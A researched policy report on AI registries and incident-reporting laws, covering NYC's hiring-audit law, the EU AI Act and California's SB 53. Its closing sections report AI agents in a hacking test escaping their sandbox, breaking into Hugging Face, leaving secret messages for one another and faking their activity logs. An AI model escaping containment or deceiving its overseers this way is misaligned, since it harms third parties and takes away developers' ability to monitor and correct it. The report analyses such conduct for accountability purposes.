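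An organisation can give a true but misleading answer when its suppliers or contractors use the AI. New York City's Buildings Department said it used no AI but allowed approved facade inspectors to use it, according to City & State (2023). A form that covers only an agency's own software will miss the inspectors' tools. State auditors later noted that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI. The city's spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that count doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

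### Evasion, avoidance and ignorance

The same gap in a registry can result from deceit, a lawful choice, or a failure to notice the system. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to find out what the organisation knew when it filed or decided not to. Cruise is the clearest case of deceit because it already had video of its car dragging a pedestrian when it left the dragging out of its crash report.

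A written assessment made before a system went into use is good evidence that an organisation avoided the rules lawfully, provided that staff actually work the way the assessment describes. Suppose an employer says its hiring program only advises recruiters. If recruiters reject nearly everyone the program ranks low, the claim looks weak, but they might have reached the same view on their own. It is more informative to look at cases where a recruiter disagreed with the ranking. If the final decision nearly always followed the ranking in those cases, the program was doing more than advising.

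Organisations that don't understand a rule tend to report too much as well as too little. Two US agencies listed items in their inventories that they later decided were not AI, a mistake that doesn't help an agency avoid work. An organisation evading a rule makes mistakes that reduce its duties and has a reason to resist correction, whereas one that overlooked a system can file as soon as someone points it out.

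Some companies, however, are deliberately ignorant. A company that suspects its software discriminates may prefer not to test it, since a bad result could be used in court. Investigators would then look for warnings that managers received but did not follow up, such as complaints from staff or a supplier's offer to run the test.

### New York City's hiring law

The best measurements of how employers respond to an AI disclosure rule come from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers in the city have had to get a bias audit before using an automated employment decision tool and notify candidates about the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its own website.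 There is no central registry, so anyone who wants an overview has to search one company at a time.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose the tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. The "impact ratio" for women is 35 / 50, or 0.7. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply. But publishing it also gives evidence to the federal discrimination regulator and to the lawyers of rejected applicants.

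The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under DCWP's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Two employers could therefore buy the same program and have different duties. An employer that weights the program's score at 40 per cent, and an interview and a written test at 30 per cent each, needs an audit. One that weights the interview at 40 per cent, and the score and the test at 30 per cent each, doesn't need one unless it also uses the score to overrule people. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that the law essentially leaves companies to decide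 whether it covers them.

### What 391 employers posted

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured what a job seeker could find. The study drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. The list combined employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers and employers from a pilot study, and it excluded businesses far from New York.

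In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their profiles on two job sites, LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the searches had missed.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
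| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The sample doesn't represent all New York employers, because Cornell graduates mostly go into professional jobs. It may also make posting look more common than it was, since the pilot study searched for published audits and found 14 employers with one. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers send to applicants.

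Wright and colleagues explain that the 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses. It might not have heard of the law or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, or posted it where the students didn't look. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Although they could count the employers that complied, they could not determine how many were required to.

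Hard-to-find pages were a problem. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported finding five companies' results in the law's first months, with the help of tips from lawyers and auditors. The pilot study had found more than twice as many within a month of the start date.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit that the students had missed. The third said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This is a lawful way to avoid the rules, and arguably a success for the law, but it does not appear in any published audit.

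### Signs that employers withheld bad results

The published audits looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer in New York published ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took the audit down. It may have stopped using the tool, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

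The auditors' accounts are the best evidence of deliberate evasion, because a client that pays for an audit knows about the law and has probably concluded that it applies. The accounts are anonymous and nobody has counted the clients, but employers can have a financial incentive to evade the law. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. As Wright and colleagues note, a federal case or a private lawsuit can cost much more, so a company's lawyers may advise it to risk the fine.

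Even a published audit can leave out the people most at risk. DCWP's rules let auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. The audits omitted 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. As a result, an employer that rarely hires from a group may never have to report how its tool treats that group.

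### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called enforcement of Local Law 144 by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP mainly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

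An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints over the two years. That count is a poor measure of compliance. A rejected applicant who received no notice has no way to know that a program was involved, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

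All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review could not have caught a company that had posted nothing. The potential violations are still the closest thing to a catch under this law, because the auditors found them in documents that employers had to publish.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. This defence is weak because DCWP looks only at published audits and relies on a hotline that loses most calls, so it would not find such evidence if it existed. According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of the tools, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.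 It also would not commit to fully investigating the violations the comptroller had found.

The two evaluations disagree about DCWP's powers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let it investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did. If the comptroller is right, DCWP could ask a large employer with no published audit how it screens applicants, which would resolve some of the cases where the reason for the missing audit is unclear.

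WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

### The EU's self-exemption

The AI Act gives companies a similar choice but requires them to leave a record of it. The Act lists fields in which AI normally counts as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 6, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, may decide that a system in one of these fields poses no significant risk. It must do one of four limited jobs:

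- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a human has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human judgement
- prepare material for a human assessment

A program that sorts job applications by language could qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants by their likely performance could not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

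The provider has to write down its reasoning before launch, give it to the authorities on request, and register the system in the EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps it and calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The amendment does shorten the entry. A provider still has to state which of the four conditions it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where the system is available.

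If 500 providers all state that their systems do preparatory work, an official can't tell from the database which claims are doubtful. The official can demand the full assessments, but has to choose which to read from little more than a name and a description of each system's purpose. Even so, the official is better placed than DCWP, because the entry shows that the system exists and that its provider decided to exempt it.

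Providers can be fined for misclassifying a system to escape the high-risk rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Database registration*, an unofficial summary on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev. The written assessment would be useful evidence because it shows what the provider believed before anyone challenged the classification. Providers can still plausibly claim that they were confused about the rules. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were only a draft when the EU published the amendment in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

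It is slightly unclear when the duty to register starts. The rules on classifying these systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't cover the article on registration, which is in a different section of the Act and, read literally, has applied since August 2026. In practice the duty will probably start with the classification rules, because until then there is no high-risk category for a provider to register under or claim an exemption from.

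The date also lets companies lawfully stay out of the database. The high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027, make only minor updates and remain unregistered for years. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

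Security exemptions will hide some entries from the public and exclude other systems entirely. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 49*, systems for police, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. The restricted section does not help the public, but it stops the police from citing secrecy as a reason to register nothing.

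### Millions of filings that disagree

In a far larger database that the EU already has, the problem is the quality of the filings. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content and send a copy of the explanation, called a statement of reasons, to this public database. Each statement must give the restriction, the facts, the legal or contractual grounds and whether software helped to detect the content or make the decision. *Automated Transparency* (2024) adds that platforms must upload statements without undue delay and risk an investigation and penalties if they don't.

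*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. All eight platforms met the formal requirements, but most left out important optional details. A significant fraction of the data was also inconsistent, either internally or with the platforms' own periodic transparency reports on moderation.

Facebook and Instagram both described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but neither marked any decision in the database as fully automated, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). A regulator who relied on the database alone would have concluded that a human took part in every decision.

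That does not prove that either platform lied, because the two filings may have used different definitions of "fully automated". For example, one may have counted a decision as partly human because an employee had written the rule that the software applied. *The DSA Transparency Database* also found that the database's structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. To find out what happened, a regulator would have to sample decisions and check the platforms' internal records of who or what made them.

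Comparing two filings from the same company is an easy way to find errors, and researchers did it with Facebook's filings without special access. It finds errors only when the filings disagree, so it would have missed a wrong figure that Facebook had entered in both.

The EU has since tried to make the filings more consistent through common reporting specifications. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, there was no empirical evidence on how well platforms followed them or whether the old inconsistencies had diminished. The paper aimed to provide that evidence.

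## What must frontier AI developers register or report?

Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly apply when training uses more than a fixed amount of computing. A company can't dispute whether it meets a numerical threshold as easily as it can dispute a phrase like "substantially assist", but usually only the developer knows how much computing it used.

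California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the Act, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained such a model or has started training one that it intends to take past that threshold. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

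| Duty | Who has it | Who gets the information | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk, reviewed yearly | Large frontier developers | The public | Frontier models |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers | The public | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Frontier models |
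| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Frontier models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | All frontier developers | The attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues | Any general-purpose model |

A smaller developer's transparency report only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

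None of this is a registry. A large developer identifies itself to the state when it sends its first risk summary, but a smaller one doesn't have to file anything unless it has an incident.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The Act has four categories of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
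2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Exfiltration means stealing them from the company's systems, which gives the thief a working copy of the model.

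A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Information doesn't count if people could already get it elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

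Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is injured, the developer does not have to report the theft under the first category. The second category is probably narrower than it looks, because a developer could argue that a cyberattack costing a hospital $10 million is not a billion-dollar risk coming true.

Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes made to answer opponents, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The whistleblower chapter kept a slightly broader definition, which also counts stolen weights if the theft leads to property damage.

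The gap matters because models have begun to cause trouble without injuring anyone. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A developer would have to report such an escape only if it caused an injury or a catastrophe, or if the model deceived the developer and the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer might not have to report a model that openly broke into another company's server.

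The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception, so if a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer could still have to report it. In practice, the developer makes the first judgement about what the test was for and how much the risk increased.

### What a report contains and who reads it

Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that fails to notice its model's deception hasn't missed the deadline. If an incident poses imminent danger to people, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be the police.

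The reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Act does not mention logs, the model's training or what the company did to fix the problem. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs developers to submit reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

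A Californian AI developer that learns more about an incident after filing its report "may" amend the report, but apparently does not have to. It could honestly file an incomplete account on day 15 and leave it incomplete, even if its engineers understand the incident much better a month later. The US road safety regulator, by contrast, requires car makers to report new information about a crash.

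Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. All the developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Act as an approach in which companies disclose evidence about their models and government bodies have the power to verify it. Verification is weaker than disclosure, at least for incidents, because the Act requires the office to review a report but gives it no specific power to inspect a model or demand the underlying records. The attorney general could presumably obtain records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was wrong.

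Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the Act if they don't.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the original bill differed markedly from California's law, but that the amendment, signed in March 2026, aligned the two. The New York law takes effect in 2027, according to an opinion piece carried by Fox News.

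New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must file a statement with the office identifying themselves and their owners, a form of registration that gives the state a list of companies but not of their models.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also requires incident reports, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) identifies it as the only US law that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own procedure for recognising incidents, which the Californian office can hardly do from a short statement. California's lawmakers had removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. Dunne writes that the three state laws appear to be intentionally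 coordinated.

The EU's rules and SB 53 both use a compute threshold but differ in almost every other respect, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53*.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| **Incident reports go to** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
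| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU comes closest to a registry of frontier models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is safe enough to leave off the list, but the Commission decides. Under the AI Act's rule on high-risk systems, by contrast, a provider can exempt itself and only has to record the decision.

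The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. In California, a developer does not have to report on a model just because an official considers it dangerous.

The AI Act does not specify how many days developers have to report incidents involving these models. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, even if no one is injured. The same theft could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

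### The federal duty that came first

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model weights. The order also covered very large computing clusters and lowered the threshold to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold but has no lower one for biological models.

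The Commerce Department began collecting information in 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected would apply to no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order that required this reporting on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. The department published neither the companies' filings nor any findings based on them, so there is no publicly known case of the requirement catching anything. Officials may have learned of training runs they hadn't known about, but the requirement lasted only 15 months and the companies' answers were confidential.

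No federal requirement has replaced it. The Governor of California's office, which is not neutral toward the Trump administration, describes Washington's approach as mainly voluntary. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to pressure states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy, including by withholding funds. According to Dunne, several states then narrowed or rolled back their laws, but the order did not stop the legislation in California, New York and Illinois.

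SB 53 could give voluntary federal standards some legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if the document's standards are at least equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the document but fails to meet its standards then breaks California law.

### What the threshold counts

Lawmakers base the threshold on computing power because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Training with that much computing power is also expensive, so the threshold excludes most small companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold drawn too broadly would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

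For the first and usually largest stage of training, called pretraining, engineers use a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. SB 53 explicitly counts both stages, along with later fine-tuning and other material changes.

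In distillation, a developer trains a small model on examples generated by a larger one. The Act does not specify whether the operations used for the large model count towards the smaller one's total. If they don't, a developer could keep a covered model for internal use and sell a very capable model that isn't covered.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took considerably fewer. These totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They should therefore be close to the totals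 that SB 53 counts, unless the models' training involved distillation.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one model passed the threshold, and one is enough. But nearly all the duties in SB 53 apply to individual frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and its summaries of internal risks could leave that model out. Reporting an incident involving that model would be "encouraged, but not required."

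Suppose a developer has an older model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a newer, more capable one trained with 8 × 10^25. Both deceive the developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report the older model's deception to the state within 15 days but does not have to report the newer model's.

An employee could still report it, because the whistleblower provisions cover any general-purpose model as long as the employer is a frontier developer. But they protect only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report must be specific and substantial. If a company has never trained or started training a model above the threshold, the provisions don't protect its staff, however capable its models are.

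New York uses California's threshold and now largely follows its law, so it probably has the same gap in incident reporting. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be well above it.

Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model exceeds the reporting threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI training, commented under backslashN's post that he had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, he thought several of them were probably below 10^26. A regulator who relied on his earlier estimate could have wrongly accused Anthropic of failing to file required reports.

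The amount of computing used to train a model is also an uncertain guide to what it can do. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) cites figures from Kaplan's article in which three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The article attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the operations used in that stage but doesn't measure how much each one improves the model.

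In July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the possibility that such thresholds would miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. SB 53's preamble states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk. It does not address whether a leading company's best models could fall below the threshold.

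The threshold still has some use. Nesov pointed out that how much it misses depends on how much computing dangerous capabilities require. In his example, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations might take 10^26 with methods three times as efficient, and a stronger model would take more. The very largest models would then remain covered for a while. But a fixed threshold covers less each time methods improve, and a developer can use better methods without telling anyone.

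Another paper from Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than models with certain characteristics. California's revenue test does a little of this, but a large company's duties still depend on which of its models pass 10^26.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. The department and the attorney general cannot, because lawmakers removed that power from the bill before passing it.

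## What did frontier reporting duties catch in 2026?

By early December 2026, no incident report from a frontier developer to California, New York or the EU had become public. The year's best-known AI incident happened in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) California said the incident did not require a report. Many details of the breach have since become public, but none are known to have come from a report under California's SB 53.

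### Who noticed the breach, and when

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

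The dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and at about this time an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the hacking test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
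| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
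| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. Hugging Face therefore made the first public discovery, without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

California's attorney general and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company found out. The attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, writes that the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert came first, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face about login details they had found. Hugging Face recognised some of these from its own investigation. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same exchange, since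 OpenAI needed Hugging Face's information to confirm the link. Neither account gives a reason why the earlier alerts did not stop the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp their significance at the time.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If OpenAI discovered this one on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the break-in was already under way. OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access of late May to warn the state in time.

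### Did the breach meet the legal definition?

About a week after the disclosure, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the breach. They tested it against the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach had caused none of these. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, and it applies only if several conditions are all met.

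The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, because the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. The agents might instead have used every means they had without hiding anything, and in July outsiders did not know which.

That changed in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log comes close to the conduct the definition describes, so this condition now looks much easier to meet than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

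The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not designed it to elicit deception or planned for an attack on a real company.

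The hardest condition to meet is that the episode must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, since the breach injured nobody, caused limited financial harm and fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law's definition of catastrophe. They also noted that most improvements in AI make its actions potentially more serious. If a gain in hacking ability were enough, nearly every new model would meet the condition.

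The opposing argument is reasonable because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and these agents did both. The dispute is therefore about how much harm such conduct could lead to. On that point, a regulator could cite OpenAI's own report, which described the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape" and warned that criminals would deliberately use groups of agents in similar attacks.

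On the facts available now, OpenAI could probably have justified either filing or not filing a report. The case for filing became stronger in August, but no court has interpreted the definition. Arnold and Llerena also noted a circular problem. A developer may need to investigate to establish whether there was deception or a greater risk, which is the kind of information incident reporting is meant to produce.

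### California's answer

On 10 August, California legislators held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

That describes the law fairly, but it doesn't explain which condition this incident failed to meet. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs, and the office does not appear to have said whether those findings changed its view.

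At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that when SB 53 passed, no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Her doubt is hard to settle from outside because the reports are confidential, so a company that correctly files nothing looks the same as one that ignores the law. New York's hiring law has a similar problem, but California's emergency office could publish the number of reports it has received without identifying anyone.

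State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

### How the facts came out

| What the public learned | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own detection and announcement |
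| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's voluntary disclosure |
| OpenAI had seen warning signs since May | OpenAI's technical report |
| Agents had faked parts of their logs | METR and Redwood Research, with access from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May | Reuters, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, as California alleges | The attorney general's investigation |

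OpenAI's report contains far more than the short statement SB 53 would have required. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a statutory report would probably leave unanswered, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before and what safeguards it had removed. OpenAI later answered all three at least partly. It also described its response, which included shutting down the research model's family by 23 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

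But OpenAI chose what to investigate and what to publish. It limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the two groups also agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

These limits affect the most important question about the company's conduct. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided that the test did not need to stop. That decision falls within the 18 days, but the researchers had agreed not to assess the company's response. The warning signs from May fall outside the period. For both, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, praised the researchers' report but said it had hardly discussed OpenAI's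 organisational failures.

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records and got little. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states for information. Alabama, another member of the coalition, issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). All of these efforts began with news that was already public, not with a report from a developer.

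### California's lawsuit
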